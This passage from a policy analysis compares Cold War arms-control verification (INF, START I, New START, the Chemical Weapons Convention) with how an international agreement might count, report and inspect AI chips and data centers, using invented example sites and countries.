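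The argument that chips are too *fungible*, or interchangeable, for arms control is partly right. A government that must give up 1,000 chips of one model can get the same computing power from other chips, bought openly and spread over many buildings. But training a large model takes chips with a lot of memory and very fast connections between them, so thousands of gaming cards in separate buildings are a poor replacement. An agreement could therefore leave out most consumer hardware at first, as long as it defined the chips it covered by memory and networking as well as speed.

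### Possession and use

INF banned possession of certain weapons and START capped possession of others, so a reliable count was enough to determine compliance with either treaty. If an AI agreement capped how many chips a country could own, its inspectors would likewise need only a complete and accurate count.

Most proposed AI rules also restrict what people do with the chips. The same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, so the number of chips shows only how quickly an owner could break the rule. Fenmoor has 18,300 H100-equivalents. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, a plausible figure for training, they would perform about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and pass the draft treaty's reporting threshold of 10²² operations in 23 minutes. An inspector could confirm that every chip was where the declaration said it was and still not know whether such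 a run had taken place.

INF did make a few exceptions based on purpose, but each also had conditions that were easier to check. The State Department text let each side use certain rockets that would otherwise have counted as banned missiles, if it used them only in research to test other objects. The rockets' stages had to differ from those of the banned types, and their launchers, limited to 35 per side, had to be fixed, above ground and at listed sites. A rocket on a truck was therefore outside the exception whatever its purpose, so Washington could rule it out without judging what Soviet engineers intended.

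A data-center agreement could use the same approach for chips that only serve finished models, for instance by requiring owners to keep them in separate halls with network connections too slow for large training runs. Inspectors could check the cables more easily than the software. The rule would make companies less flexible, because many now move the same chips between training and serving as demand changes. It would also be less secure than the rocket rule, since replacing cables is much quicker than building a mobile launcher.

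### Four possible units

The main candidates for counting are chips, H100-equivalents, megawatts of electrical capacity, and the total operations in a training run. They differ most in how well someone outside the company can check them.

| Unit | From outside the site | During an inspection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A rough estimate from power capacity | Count the servers and open a sample | Faster chips add computing power without changing the count |
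| H100-equivalents | A rougher estimate, which also needs a guess at the model | Count each model and multiply by its agreed speed | The parties must agree on a speed for every model |
| Megawatts | Fairly visible in substations, generators and cooling equipment | Read meters and electricity bills | The same power supports very different amounts of computing |
| Total operations | Almost nothing | Examine logs, or devices that monitor the chips | The owner controls most of the records |

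A data center's electricity capacity gives only a rough estimate of how many chips it holds. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI put the capacity of Colossus 2, a data center belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 946 megawatts in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That implies about 676,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, but about 473,000 at 2 kilowatts. The difference of more than 200,000 chips depends entirely on what hardware the analyst assumes is inside.

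The estimate of computing power is even less certain. If the chips were all H100s at 1.4 kilowatts, the site would have 676,000 H100-equivalents. If they were a newer model that drew 2 kilowatts and worked 2.5 times as fast, the site would have fewer chips but nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. These are illustrations, not estimates of what xAI has installed, but the computing power allowed under a limit in megawatts could differ by almost a factor of two depending on the chip.

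Power draw still allows a rough check on a large site, as at Fenmoor, but helps little with small ones. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 average American homes, and would not stand out in an ordinary office building.

An agreement can use more than one unit. START I limited deployed missiles and bombers, the warheads attributed to them, and total missile throw-weight, which it capped at 3,600 metric tons per side. A data-center agreement could set its limits in H100-equivalents, since these come closest to measuring what matters. Inspectors would count chips by model, and analysts would compare the counts with the power supply. Only rules about training would require counting total operations, and the parties would need some way to monitor the chips before they could trust those figures.

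### Where to set the threshold

Proposals and laws set very different thresholds. Some apply to hardware and others to training runs, so the table converts the training thresholds into the number of H100s that would reach them in 90 days at 40 percent of top speed.

| Rule | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty, register of clusters | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 16 |
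| MIRI's draft treaty, report before training | 10²² operations | 4 for 90 days |
| EU AI Act, extra duties for the most capable models | 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 for 90 days |
| California's SB 53, duties for frontier developers | 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 for 90 days |
| US executive order of 2023, reports on clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | 100,000 |

Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The European and Californian rules are domestic regulations for the few companies that train the largest models, whereas MIRI wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence in secret. The size threshold for clusters in MIRI's register would be less than one six-thousandth of the threshold in the executive order.

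The conversion also shows a gap between MIRI's two thresholds. A cluster of 15 H100s is too small for the register, but at 40 percent of top speed it would complete a run of 10²² operations in less than three weeks. The state would have to report the run in advance, but the hardware would not be on the inspectors' list. Lowering the cluster threshold would close the gap but lengthen an already long list. The alternative is to accept that small runs are nearly impossible to police. The register works better for much larger runs, since 15 H100s would need more than 50 years to reach 10²⁵ operations.

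As chips get faster, a fixed threshold covers smaller installations. It takes three eight-chip H100 servers to exceed MIRI's limit. Nvidia's later B200 is a little more than twice as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so a single eight-chip B200 server exceeds it. If the speed of a single chip doubled every two years, then by about 2030, eight years after the H100 came out, one chip would equal 16 H100s. Two such chips in one place would exceed the limit, so the register could include many of the people MIRI wants to leave out.

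As training methods improve, a threshold has to fall to keep covering the same capabilities. If the computing needed for a given result halves every year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 10²⁴ after three years, and the old threshold would miss it. Faster chips would meanwhile push more machines above any given threshold, so lowering it would make the list of declared machines even longer. Negotiators could raise the threshold to keep the list manageable, but then more of the dangerous work would go undeclared. A limit in megawatts avoids the long list, but it becomes looser whenever owners install more efficient chips.

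START I's criteria went out of date much more slowly. The size criteria in the State Department's *Annex 12 to the Inspection Protocol* came from missiles that existed at signature, such as a length of 8.2 meters and a diameter of 2.3 meters on the Soviet side. The annex also covers the arrival of new types and the retirement of old ones, but these were occasional events. An AI agreement would need a technical body that could revise its thresholds every year or so without new ratification. Governments may hesitate to grant that power, since each revision could bring more of their companies' equipment under inspection.

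### Tiers for commercial chemicals

Negotiators have written declaration rules for a large civilian industry before, in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The convention had to cover substances with everyday uses. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of some inks and can also be turned into mustard gas.

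The Convention defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the Convention also sorts chemicals into lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Whether a state must declare a plant depends on the chemical's schedule and the yearly quantity.

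| Chemicals | Example | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and close precursors, with few civilian uses | Sarin | 100 grams a year | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2: precursors with moderate civilian use | Thiodiglycol | 1 metric ton a year | 10 metric tons a year |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene | 30 metric tons a year | 200 metric tons a year |
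| Other organic chemicals | Many common solvents | 200 metric tons a year | 200 metric tons a year |

The figures for Schedule 2 are those for most of its chemicals, and a few especially toxic ones have lower thresholds.

Data centers could be divided into tiers too. As an illustration, a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents might need only a line in a national register, a site above 1,000 would need a full entry like Fenmoor's, and only sites above 10,000 would receive routine inspections. Negotiators could then keep MIRI's low threshold without promising to inspect every small server room. Small firms would also avoid most of the cost, because they would declare their clusters without undergoing routine inspections.

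The chemical tiers have two advantages that would be hard to reproduce for computing power. First, the amount of mustard gas that a ton of thiodiglycol can make doesn't change from year to year, so the thresholds can stay the same for decades. Second, anyone combining the output of several small plants has to move drums or tankers between them, which takes time and leaves shipping papers, whereas the owners of several small computing clusters can combine them over a network.

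## Regular updates and notifications of change

The figures in the INF memorandum were seven months old when the treaty took effect. Article IX, in NTI's *INF Treaty Text* (1987), therefore gave each side 30 days from that date to send updated figures in every category. Each side then sent an update within 30 days after each six-month period ended. START I used the same two deadlines, and New START kept the six-month interval.

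An INF update listed the changes since the last exchange, including any still under way, and their net effect. Under START I, each side had to send all its data again, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Notifications*, except that for six annexes it could state that nothing had changed. A full copy takes longer to prepare, but the receiver can compare it line by line with its own running record. With a list of changes, one missed entry makes every later total wrong.

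START I also required a forecast. By February 1 each year, each side reported how many deployed weapons of each type it expected to have at the end of the year, and how many it planned to convert or destroy. George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev had agreed on this at their June 1990 summit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications* explains that the plans were not binding. But a party that later expected to exceed its forecast had to correct it at least 30 days before doing so.

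### Deadlines for notifications

Article VIII of the treaty, in Equipo Nizkor's *START I*, lists ten classes of notification, including those for movements, eliminations, flight tests and new types of weapon. A report hosted by the Federation of American Scientists counts 82 types of notification. The notifications helped each side prepare its inspections and understand what its satellites detected.

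| Event | INF | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Non-deployed missile moves between facilities | Within 48 hours of arrival | Within 48 hours of arrival |
| Deployed mobile launcher relocates | Within 48 hours of arrival | At least 24 hours before departure, then within 48 hours of arrival |
| Missile elimination | 30 days ahead, then within 48 hours afterwards | 30 days ahead, then usually within five days of completion |
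| New facility | Forbidden, except elimination sites, with 30 days' notice | 30 days ahead, or 90 days for a missile plant |
| Changed site boundary | Forbidden, except at elimination sites | Within five days |
| New missile silo | Not covered | Within five days after digging begins |
| Flight test | Banned; research rockets needed ten days' notice | At least 24 hours ahead |
| Other change in the data | In the next update | Within five days |

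The flight-test rule came from a separate agreement of May 1988. Russian Life (2009) describes it as requiring notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area. START I also required notice of the radio frequencies on which the missile would transmit its measurements, and whether the owner would encrypt those measurements.

Advance notice mostly applied where the other side had something to do before the event. An INF notice of an elimination named the airport where inspectors should land and estimated when they would leave it for the site. The 90 days' notice of a new missile plant gave the other side time to prepare permanent monitoring at the plant's gates.

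Most movements required notification only after the missile had arrived, probably because a mobile missile is safer when the enemy does not know where it is. Ordinary road patrols required no notification as long as the launcher stayed inside its deployment area, which could cover 125,000 square kilometers, a little less than England.

New START simplified this system. The Congressional Research Service calls its monitoring less costly and complex than START I's, and one difference was in how eliminations were checked. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New START ABA*, an official American commentary, a country destroying a solid-fuel missile sent one message when it began, naming the method, and another when it finished. The other side could then inspect the remains within 30 days instead of watching the destruction. A burned-out or emptied motor case usually had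 to stay in the open, visible to satellites, for 60 days.

The US State Department had counted more than 25,000 New START notifications by early 2023, when Russia suspended its participation. That is about 2,000 a year, or five or six a day, for the two countries together.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The centers in Washington and Moscow carried updates and notifications, announcements of inspections, and requests to open garage roofs so satellites could see inside. Under START I, a center had to acknowledge each notification within an hour of receiving it, so the sender had a record of its arrival. All times were in Greenwich Mean Time, which avoided arguments over deadlines between two countries that each span many time zones.

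New START's rules, in NTI's *Annex on Notifications*, required notifications to follow standard formats in which the sender filled in every field not marked "If Applicable". Each message carried an identification code with the year and a number, which made a missing message easier to notice. Under START I, one event needed only one message, even if it changed several parts of the database. Site diagrams and photographs followed through diplomatic channels within 48 hours.

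Neither side could publish the other's original messages, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002). Each government, not the centers, judged whether a message was true.

A data-center agreement could copy the forms, code numbers and acknowledgments almost unchanged, but the attachments would be much longer. A START I message about a mobile missile included one unique identifier, whereas a message about a delivery of 2,500 chips might include 2,500 serial numbers. Computers would therefore have to do most of the comparing.

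### One missile on the move

Suppose Russia moved one SS-25 and its launcher between two bases in June 1995. Russia had declared 18 missiles at the first base and 27 at the second. START I had taken effect the previous December, so its first six-month period ran from January 1 to June 30.

| Date | Event or message |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Moscow announces that one launcher with its missile will leave the first base on June 10, and names the destination |
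| June 10 | The launcher leaves |
| June 14 | The crew records its position and the time, as it must at least every four days outside the deployment area |
| June 16 | The launcher arrives |
| June 18 | Deadline for reporting the arrival, with both dates, the recorded positions and the missile's unique identifier |
| June 30 | The six-month period ends |
| July 30 | Deadline for the update, with data as of June 30 |

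If the crew could not leave on time, Russia had to report the change at least 12 hours before the scheduled date. It had to send another message if the delay exceeded four days. The trip could take no more than 25 days. Russia could have no more than 15 percent of its deployed road-mobile launchers, or five launchers if that was more, outside their home areas for relocation at once.

An American analyst who saw the launcher in a satellite image on June 12 would already know why it was on the road. After the second message, the analyst would lower the first base's count to 17 and raise the second's to 28. The July update had to give the same counts and an unchanged national total. If it still gave 18 for the first base, Moscow would have counted one missile twice, and Washington could tell which one from the identifier in the June message.

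This check works because the same event appears twice, in a message within days and in a full list within months. Moscow could not have hidden the missile after announcing its move without contradicting its own message. The check could not reveal a missile that Moscow had never declared.

### When reporting could stop in a crisis

START I allowed either side to stop most of its reporting in a crisis, during an *operational dispersal*. This meant sending its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers away from their bases so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. Regular reports of their whereabouts would have undermined this. The treaty set no limit on how often a party could disperse its forces, how many weapons could take part or how long a dispersal could last.

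The dispersing side had to report when the dispersal began, and why, within 18 hours of its start. It could then suspend most notifications, refuse inspections and requests for displays, and stop eliminating weapons, but it had to say which of these obligations it was suspending. It still had to announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement and report any eliminations that continued. The numerical limits stayed in force.

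Within three days of declaring the dispersal over, the dispersing side had to send either all the notifications it had held back or a complete new set of data, along with reports of any movements still under way. If it chose the new data, it still had to send the missed notifications about flight tests, throw-weight and new types. It also had to give the location of every bomber that had not returned to base. The other side could resume inspections after four days, and could ask for up to two extra displays of missiles or bombers within 30 days.

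Exercises had tighter rules. A practice dispersal of mobile missiles could last no more than 30 days, and each side could hold only two in any two calendar years. A country that wanted to hide its missiles for longer had to claim a real emergency, which would alarm the other side.

Data centers cannot leave their sites, so the military reason for the exemption applies only weakly to them. A government at war might still want to stop sending the enemy an updated list of its most valuable computing sites. But a three-month gap in reporting would matter more for data centers than for missiles, because a data center can finish a large training run in that time. In 90 days at 40 percent of top speed, Fenmoor's 18,300 H100-equivalents would perform about 5.7 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly six times the European threshold for the most capable models. An AI agreement should therefore limit any suspension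 to a few weeks and require chip-monitoring devices to keep recording throughout, so that inspectors can read the data later.

### How quickly a declaration of computing power ages

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 each year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, performance after *t* years is 2.5ᵗ times the declared figure, or about 1.6 times after half a year. The table applies this formula to a system declared at 100,000 H100-equivalents.

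| Age of the figure | Growth factor | Actual size |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.08 | 108,000 |
| 90 days | 1.25 | 125,000 |
| Six months | 1.58 | 158,000 |
| Seven months | 1.71 | 171,000 |

The treaties allowed 30 days to prepare each six-monthly update, so the latest full figures could be seven months old just before a new update arrived.

Missile numbers changed much more slowly. START I capped deployed missiles and bombers at 2,100 three years after entry into force and at 1,600 four years after that. A party that kept exactly to this schedule would have removed about 63 every six months, or 3 to 4 percent of its force.

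The 2.5 figure describes the leading systems over time, but an individual site grows less smoothly. A data center's declaration might stay accurate for a year and then be wrong by 50,000 chips on the day a new hall opens. A binding cap would slow the growth of national totals, although owners would keep replacing and moving chips. The table is therefore most relevant to the largest sites under an agreement that requires reporting but sets no cap. More frequent updates would help with steady growth, but a new hall could still go undeclared for weeks, so these sites also need to send notifications of specific events.

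### Three reporting rules at one site

Brackwell is an invented data center that starts the year with 100,000 H100s. Each month it receives 10,000 new chips in four deliveries and retires 4,000 old ones in two shipments. It also sends 300 faulty chips away for repair and gets 300 repaired ones back. The site therefore gains 6,000 chips a month and has 136,000 after six months.

There are three main ways to report this:

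- **Fixed updates:** the government sends a complete new entry every six months.
- **Threshold:** the operator compares the count with the last reported figure at the end of each month, and the government sends a message if it has changed by 5 percent or more.
- **Continuous registry:** every shipment into or out of the site produces an entry within 48 hours.

| | Fixed updates | 5 percent threshold | Registry |
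|---|---|---|---|
| Four deliveries a month | No message | Count toward the threshold | 4 messages |
| Two shipments of retired chips a month | No message | Count toward the threshold | 2 messages |
| One repair shipment out and one back a month | No message | Cancel out | 2 messages |
| **Messages in six months** | **1** | **5** | **48** |
| **Largest error in the chip count** | **36,000** | **12,000** | **About 2,500** |

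Under the threshold rule, Brackwell triggers a message at the end of each of the first four months. The last reported figure is then 124,000, and 5 percent of that is 6,200. The fifth month's growth of 6,000 is below that, so the next message comes after the sixth month, when the count is 12,000 above the last report. With a 10 percent threshold, there would be only two messages in the whole period.

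The operator has to measure the change from the last reported figure. If the rule compared each month with the one before, an operator could expand a site by 4.9 percent a month, or about 77 percent a year, without sending a message. A percentage threshold also allows too large a change at very large sites, since 5 percent of 500,000 chips is more than all the chips at Fenmoor. Negotiators could add a fixed number, so that a change of 5,000 chips would always require a message.

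A threshold measured in chips would also miss the gain from faster chips. If Brackwell's new chips are 2.5 times as fast as its old ones, the site adds 25,000 H100-equivalents each month and removes 4,000. After six months it has 36 percent more chips but 126 percent more computing power. If it had retired as many chips as it received, its chip count would not have changed and it would never have crossed the threshold. Like a limit, the threshold works better in H100-equivalents. Measured that way, it would trigger a message from Brackwell every month.

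The registry gives the most accurate picture, but it produces a lot of data. Brackwell would generate 96 messages a year, so about 20 such sites would match the yearly traffic of New START. Software could easily handle that volume, but mistakes would be harder to deal with. If the registry followed individual chips, Brackwell would produce 87,600 entries in six months, and an error rate of one in a thousand would leave nearly 90 discrepancies to explain. Most would be typing errors or chips that a repair firm had replaced, but a few missing chips could indicate diversion.

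Rival governments are also unlikely to give each other a live view of every shipment. Each country could instead keep a continuous registry at home and send the other side less information. It could report changes above the threshold within five days, as START I required for other changes in the data, and send a complete update every 90 days, the interval in MIRI's draft treaty. Sites too small for routine inspections could appear only in the 90-day updates.

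The update could then be used to check the notifications, as it was for the SS-25, provided the notifications reported deliveries and retirements separately. If Brackwell started with 100,000 chips, and the notifications showed 60,000 arriving and 24,000 leaving over six months, the update should show 136,000. If it showed 130,000, the government would have to account for the missing 6,000.

### What to report in advance

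The missile rules suggest requiring advance notice where the other side needs time to prepare, or where it would be hard to reconstruct the event later. Everything else can be reported afterwards. A possible set of deadlines for data centers would be:

| Event | Deadline | Nearest rule in START I |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of a large site | 30 days before work begins | New facility: 30 days ahead |
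| First power-up of a site or hall | 90 days ahead | New missile plant: 90 days before the first missile leaves |
| Transfer of 5,000 or more chips | Three days before departure, then within 48 hours of arrival | Relocation: 24 hours before departure, then within 48 hours of arrival |
| Fast new link between two sites | 30 days ahead | None |
| Destruction of chips to meet a limit | 30 days ahead | Elimination: 30 days ahead |
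| Smaller deliveries, retirements and repairs | Within five days if they pass the threshold, otherwise in the next update | Other changes in data: within five days |
| Loss through fire, flood or theft | Within five days | Accidental loss: within five days |

Construction is easy to announce in advance because a developer needs land, permits and a power connection long before work starts. Analysts can also use early notice to decide which building sites to watch. If they later find a large, unannounced site with its own substation, they have a reason to ask about it.

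The longest notice period should come before first power-up. Before the machines are running, inspectors can walk through the hall, count the racks and install monitoring devices without interrupting any customer's work. After power-up, each of these steps costs the operator money and may expose a customer's data.

Delays would be common. For most postponed activities, START I required a new notice only if the delay was more than twice the notice period. Under that rule, an operator who gave 90 days' notice could be almost six months late without telling anyone. A data-center rule should require a correction after a week or two, so that inspectors do not arrive at an unfinished building.

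MIRI's draft treaty would require 14 days' notice of transfers, much more than START I required for moving a missile. At Brackwell, this would mean 48 advance notices in six months, and faulty chips would wait two weeks before going for repair. Limiting advance notice to large transfers would avoid most of these notices and delays. To keep owners from splitting a large transfer into small ones, the rule could count all shipments between the same two places in a month as one transfer. If the 10,000 chips Brackwell receives each month all came from one factory, a single notice listing the month's delivery dates would cover them.

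Thirty days' notice of a fast new link would let inspectors examine the equipment beforehand, but an operator who wanted to hide the link would not send the notice.

The deadlines also have to leave time for companies to report to their governments. When an American bomber was damaged beyond repair, the report began inside the government. An Air Force instruction in the Federation of American Scientists' *Administrative Tools* includes a checklist for approving such notifications. A report about a data center would begin with a private operator, who might first have to hear from a tenant or a repair firm. If the agreement gave governments five days to report a change, national law would have to give companies only two or three.

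## Baseline inspections of the first declaration

The INF parties had one 60-day period to check the whole first declaration on site. It began 30 days after the treaty took effect and ran from July 1 to August 29, 1988. American inspectors could visit 130 declared sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet inspectors could visit 31 American sites in the United States and Western Europe.

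### Five months to prepare

The US government had no organization for this work when Reagan signed the treaty. He ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency on January 15, 1988, according to Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*. About 40 people reported for work in February in a vacant office at the Coast Guard's headquarters in Washington. Early estimates were that the agency would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

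The treaty allowed each side to list 200 approved inspectors and send ten on a baseline team, so the agency formed 20 teams. Each had a leader, a deputy, at least two linguists and several missile specialists. Some specialists came from the American units whose missiles would be destroyed under the treaty. Both countries held mock inspections that spring, while their delegations agreed on procedures and more than three dozen message formats.

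In late June, eight teams flew to Frankfurt and four to Yokota, near Tokyo, so they could make repeated trips without returning to the United States. At times during the summer, fewer than 15 of the agency's 120 staff were in Washington. *The INF Treaty*, an account by Lajoie, the agency's first director, gives an average pace of two inspections a day.

Harahan counts 130 Soviet sites, whereas Lajoie counts 133 "inspectable activities" at 117 locations, probably because some locations had more than one entry, as Postavy did. A data-center campus with four buildings and three operators could likewise be counted as one site or several, so an agreement should define a site before anyone plans inspections.

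### From Moscow to the signed report

The first American inspection was at Rechitsa, an SS-20 base in what is now Belarus. Sixteen hours before the team landed, the United States told the Soviet Union the inspectors' names, when they would arrive and when their leader would name a site, but not which site it would be.

Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley's team reached Moscow on the morning of July 1. Kelley had to wait at least four hours before naming Rechitsa as the inspection site, and his Soviet escorts then had nine hours to get the team there by plane and bus. The base commander briefed the team for about an hour, showing a diagram of the site and giving the exact number of treaty-limited items present. The inspection began at 4:01 a.m. local time on July 2.

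The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* listed six missiles, six launchers and six garages at Rechitsa as of November 1987. The inspectors could look inside any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold a declared item. They had 24 hours and finished in about eight. Kelley's team then wrote a report in English and Russian giving the type of inspection, the site and the numbers found. Kelley and the Soviet escort leader signed two copies. The report contained only facts, and officials in Washington later decided whether the findings amounted to compliance.

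A missile can be driven off a base in nine hours, so the inspection protocol gave the host one hour from the time set for naming the site to stop missiles, stages, launchers and support equipment from leaving. The ban lasted until the inspectors arrived.

The Soviet side knew that the Americans would probably visit every listed site that summer, but not in what order, so a commander could have moved an undeclared missile weeks earlier.

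By August 29 the Americans had made 114 inspections covering 129 sites: 79 operating bases, 19 storage sites, 12 repair shops, eight elimination sites, six training sites, three factories and two test ranges. The only site not covered was the Votkinsk missile plant, where a permanent American team had been stationed at the gates since July. Soviet inspectors made 31 baseline inspections.

### Measuring one of each item

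Inspectors used the declared dimensions to decide what to open, so they also needed to know that those dimensions were right. The two governments agreed in May 1988 that one team from each side could check the technical data once, at the elimination sites. The host had to display at least eight to twelve of each item where that many existed, and the visitors picked one at random to weigh and measure.

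Commander John Williams led the American team to six Soviet sites. Soviet officials at first refused to take an SS-20 out of its canister, saying it became unstable outside, but they eventually agreed. According to Lajoie, the missile's two stages were then separated, and the Americans measured and weighed each stage with their own equipment. Harahan notes that the team's measurements became the standard for every later American inspection.

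The same procedure would suit chips well. For each declared chip model, the operator could present a dozen servers, and inspectors could choose one, record its memory and power draw, and run an agreed speed test. Inspectors could buy some models on the open market for comparison, but not those that companies such as Google design for their own data centers. Unlike the INF check, this one would have to be repeated for each new generation of chips. The procedure should also specify who opens the server, to prevent disputes during the inspection.

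### Errors in the first figures

The two governments corrected some errors before any inspector traveled. The American site entries for deployed launchers in the 1987 memorandum add up to 224, but the declared total was 214. In May 1988 the governments exchanged notes correcting the data. One correction reduced the declared number of launchers at Wueschheim, a base in West Germany, from 31 to 21, which made the site entries match the total. Other corrections raised the declared number of missiles at a depot in Pueblo, Colorado, from 111 to 120 and replaced one planned Soviet elimination site with another.

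A change to the data on the SS-23, a shorter-range Soviet missile, mattered more for inspections. The memorandum listed the length of the missile's stage as 5.17 meters, and the governments reduced this to 4.56 meters. Inspectors could open only things large enough to hold a declared item, so the longer figure might have kept them from opening a container that held a real SS-23 stage.

Each side then issued updated data as of June 1, 1988, when the treaty took effect. Together they declared 7,771 items, including launchers and support equipment. Harahan reports no disputes over numbers at the sites, but says inspectors observed and recorded 7,681 items, a little over 1 percent fewer than declared. Part of the difference could be due to eliminations, which began on July 22, before the baseline inspections ended, or to Votkinsk, which had no baseline inspection.

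The June update also explains why the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles when the main totals of November 1987 add up to 2,619.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main totals, November 1987 | 867 | 1,752 | 2,619 |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missiles, listed separately | 0 | 84 | 84 |
| **All missiles, November 1987** | **867** | **1,836** | **2,703** |
| Net change by June 1, 1988 | −21 | +10 | −11 |
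| **All missiles, June 1, 1988** | **846** | **1,846** | **2,692** |

The Soviet Union had tested the SSC-X-4 but never deployed it, so the memorandum listed it in a separate section, outside the main totals. The rest of the difference is a net change over seven months. Some Soviet numbers rose, perhaps because workers finished missiles still in production. For example, the memorandum implies 650 SS-20s in November, and Harahan gives the number destroyed as 654. The American drop of 21 missiles is harder to explain. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that the United States had destroyed 22 missiles by mid-July, mostly by launching them. That number is close to the drop, but the article dated the launches after the treaty took effect, when the lower total already applied.

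### START I and New START

START I's baseline inspections began on March 1, 1995, and covered 71 facilities in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan and 38 in the United States. They lasted 120 days, according to Gregory Govan, who then directed the inspection agency. American inspectors therefore had twice as long as in the 1988 INF baseline to visit just over half as many sites, although many were more complicated.

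The tools were still simple. The U.S. Department of State's *Annex 8 Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* allowed each American team five 30-meter measuring tapes and ten 3-meter ones. The site boundary mattered more than the tools. The parties state in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements* that, as a general rule with few exceptions, inspectors may examine everything inside the boundary on a site diagram. For a data center, that boundary should include the storeroom, the workshop and the loading dock, as it does in the entry for Fenmoor.

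Under New START, the parties exchanged new declarations and checked them through ordinary inspections, with no separate baseline round. The treaty took effect 14 months after START I expired, and each side already had 15 years of updates, notifications and inspection reports on the other's forces. An analyst who saw an unexpected figure for a missile base could compare it with the last START I figure and with satellite images taken since.

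Like INF, a first agreement on AI chips would have no such record to draw on. It would also cover far more items, and its parties would lack the decades of satellite surveillance that had already let Washington estimate how many SS-20s to expect.

### The opening stock of chips

The *opening stock* is everything that already exists when an agreement takes effect. INF's opening stock was about 2,700 missiles, held only by the two armed forces and their contractors. Chip makers have sold millions of AI chips, and no government recorded where each one went. Some buyers have resold their chips, scrapped them or smuggled them into countries to which American export rules forbid selling them.

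Governments could begin counting either by collecting declarations from data center operators or by using chip makers' sales records.

| | Operators' declarations | Chip makers' sales records |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Hundreds or thousands of firms | A few large firms |
| What the figures show | Where chips are now | How many chips left the maker, and the first buyer |
| Main omission | Sites that nobody declares | Resale, scrapping, smuggling and chips made for the maker's own use |
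| How to test them | Visit the site | Compare with the buyers' accounts |

Sales records give a better estimate of the total number of chips than operators' declarations do, because a few companies make nearly all the chips and keep accounts for their own purposes. But the first buyer is often a server manufacturer or a distributor in another country, so the records are a poor guide to where the chips are. Inspectors need locations, and operators' declarations are better for that, so the declarations should be the formal baseline, with sales records as a check on them.

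The check would be more useful to Washington than to Beijing. American companies sold many of the chips now in China, so Washington could compare part of a Chinese declaration with records in its own country. Most of the chips in American data centers also come from American companies, so Beijing would have to rely on records that the US government could influence. China would probably want chipmakers in both countries to give the same lists of serial numbers to both governments or to a joint body.

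### When the two records disagree

Norland is an invented country whose operators declare 5 million AI chips. The makers' records list 5.7 million sold to buyers in Norland, a difference of 700,000. When analysts match serial numbers, they find that 150,000 of the declared chips were originally sold to buyers in other countries. Only 4.85 million of the chips sold in Norland therefore appear in its declarations, so 850,000 are missing, which is 150,000 more than the difference between the totals.

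Most of the missing chips could have ordinary explanations:

| Explanation | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed or recycled | 250,000 | Recyclers' records, with serial numbers |
| Resold abroad | 200,000 | Export papers and the new owner's declaration |
| In warehouses or on trucks | 100,000 | Distributors' stock lists |
| In clusters too small to declare | 120,000 | Invoices and a sample of visits |
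| Returned to the maker | 80,000 | Warranty records |
| **Explained** | **750,000** | |
| **Unexplained** | **100,000** | |

Investigators would work through the unexplained chips in order:

1. Group them by first buyer, since a few large orders are easier to trace than thousands of small ones.
2. Ask each buyer for proof of where the chips went, then ask the next owner, until the trail reaches a site, a recycler or a dead end.
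3. Visit the last known address, and any site where the owner says the chips are now.
4. Compare the dead ends. If several lead to the same reseller, its other sales need checking too.

The 100,000 chips are less than 2 percent of those sold in Norland, not much more than the unexplained 1 percent in the INF count. But they would fill nearly five sites the size of Fenmoor. If they were all H100s in one cluster, running at 40 percent of top speed, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days.

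Some missing chips will never turn up, because firms go bankrupt and lose records. The agreement could borrow from START I's rule for launch canisters and treat a missing chip as existing, counting it against Norland's limit, until someone shows otherwise. Norland's government would then have a reason to press its companies for records. A small allowance for old chips would keep the rule from punishing honest losses.

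The 150,000 chips that came from elsewhere need a different approach. Some owners bought them legally second-hand, but others may have imported them in breach of American rules and will not declare them if doing so leads to prosecution or confiscation. An amnesty for chips declared within the first 90 days would bring more of them onto the list. The American government would dislike rewarding smugglers, but without an amnesty the first declaration would omit the chips the government most wants to find.

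### How many inspectors it would take

Suppose Norland has 130 sites with more than 10,000 chips each, as many sites as the Soviet Union declared in 1988. The sites average 30,000 chips, in 3,750 eight-chip servers. The estimate below assumes a ten-person team whose members each do eight hours of useful work a day.

| Task at one site | Assumption | Inspector-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count all the servers | 200 an hour | 19 |
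| Open 100 servers and read serial numbers | 20 minutes each | 33 |
| Search storerooms, workshop and loading dock | One inspector for a day | 8 |
| Compare purchase and power records with the declaration | Three inspectors for a day | 24 |
| Briefing, report and signature | Ten inspectors for two hours | 20 |
| **Total** | | **104** |

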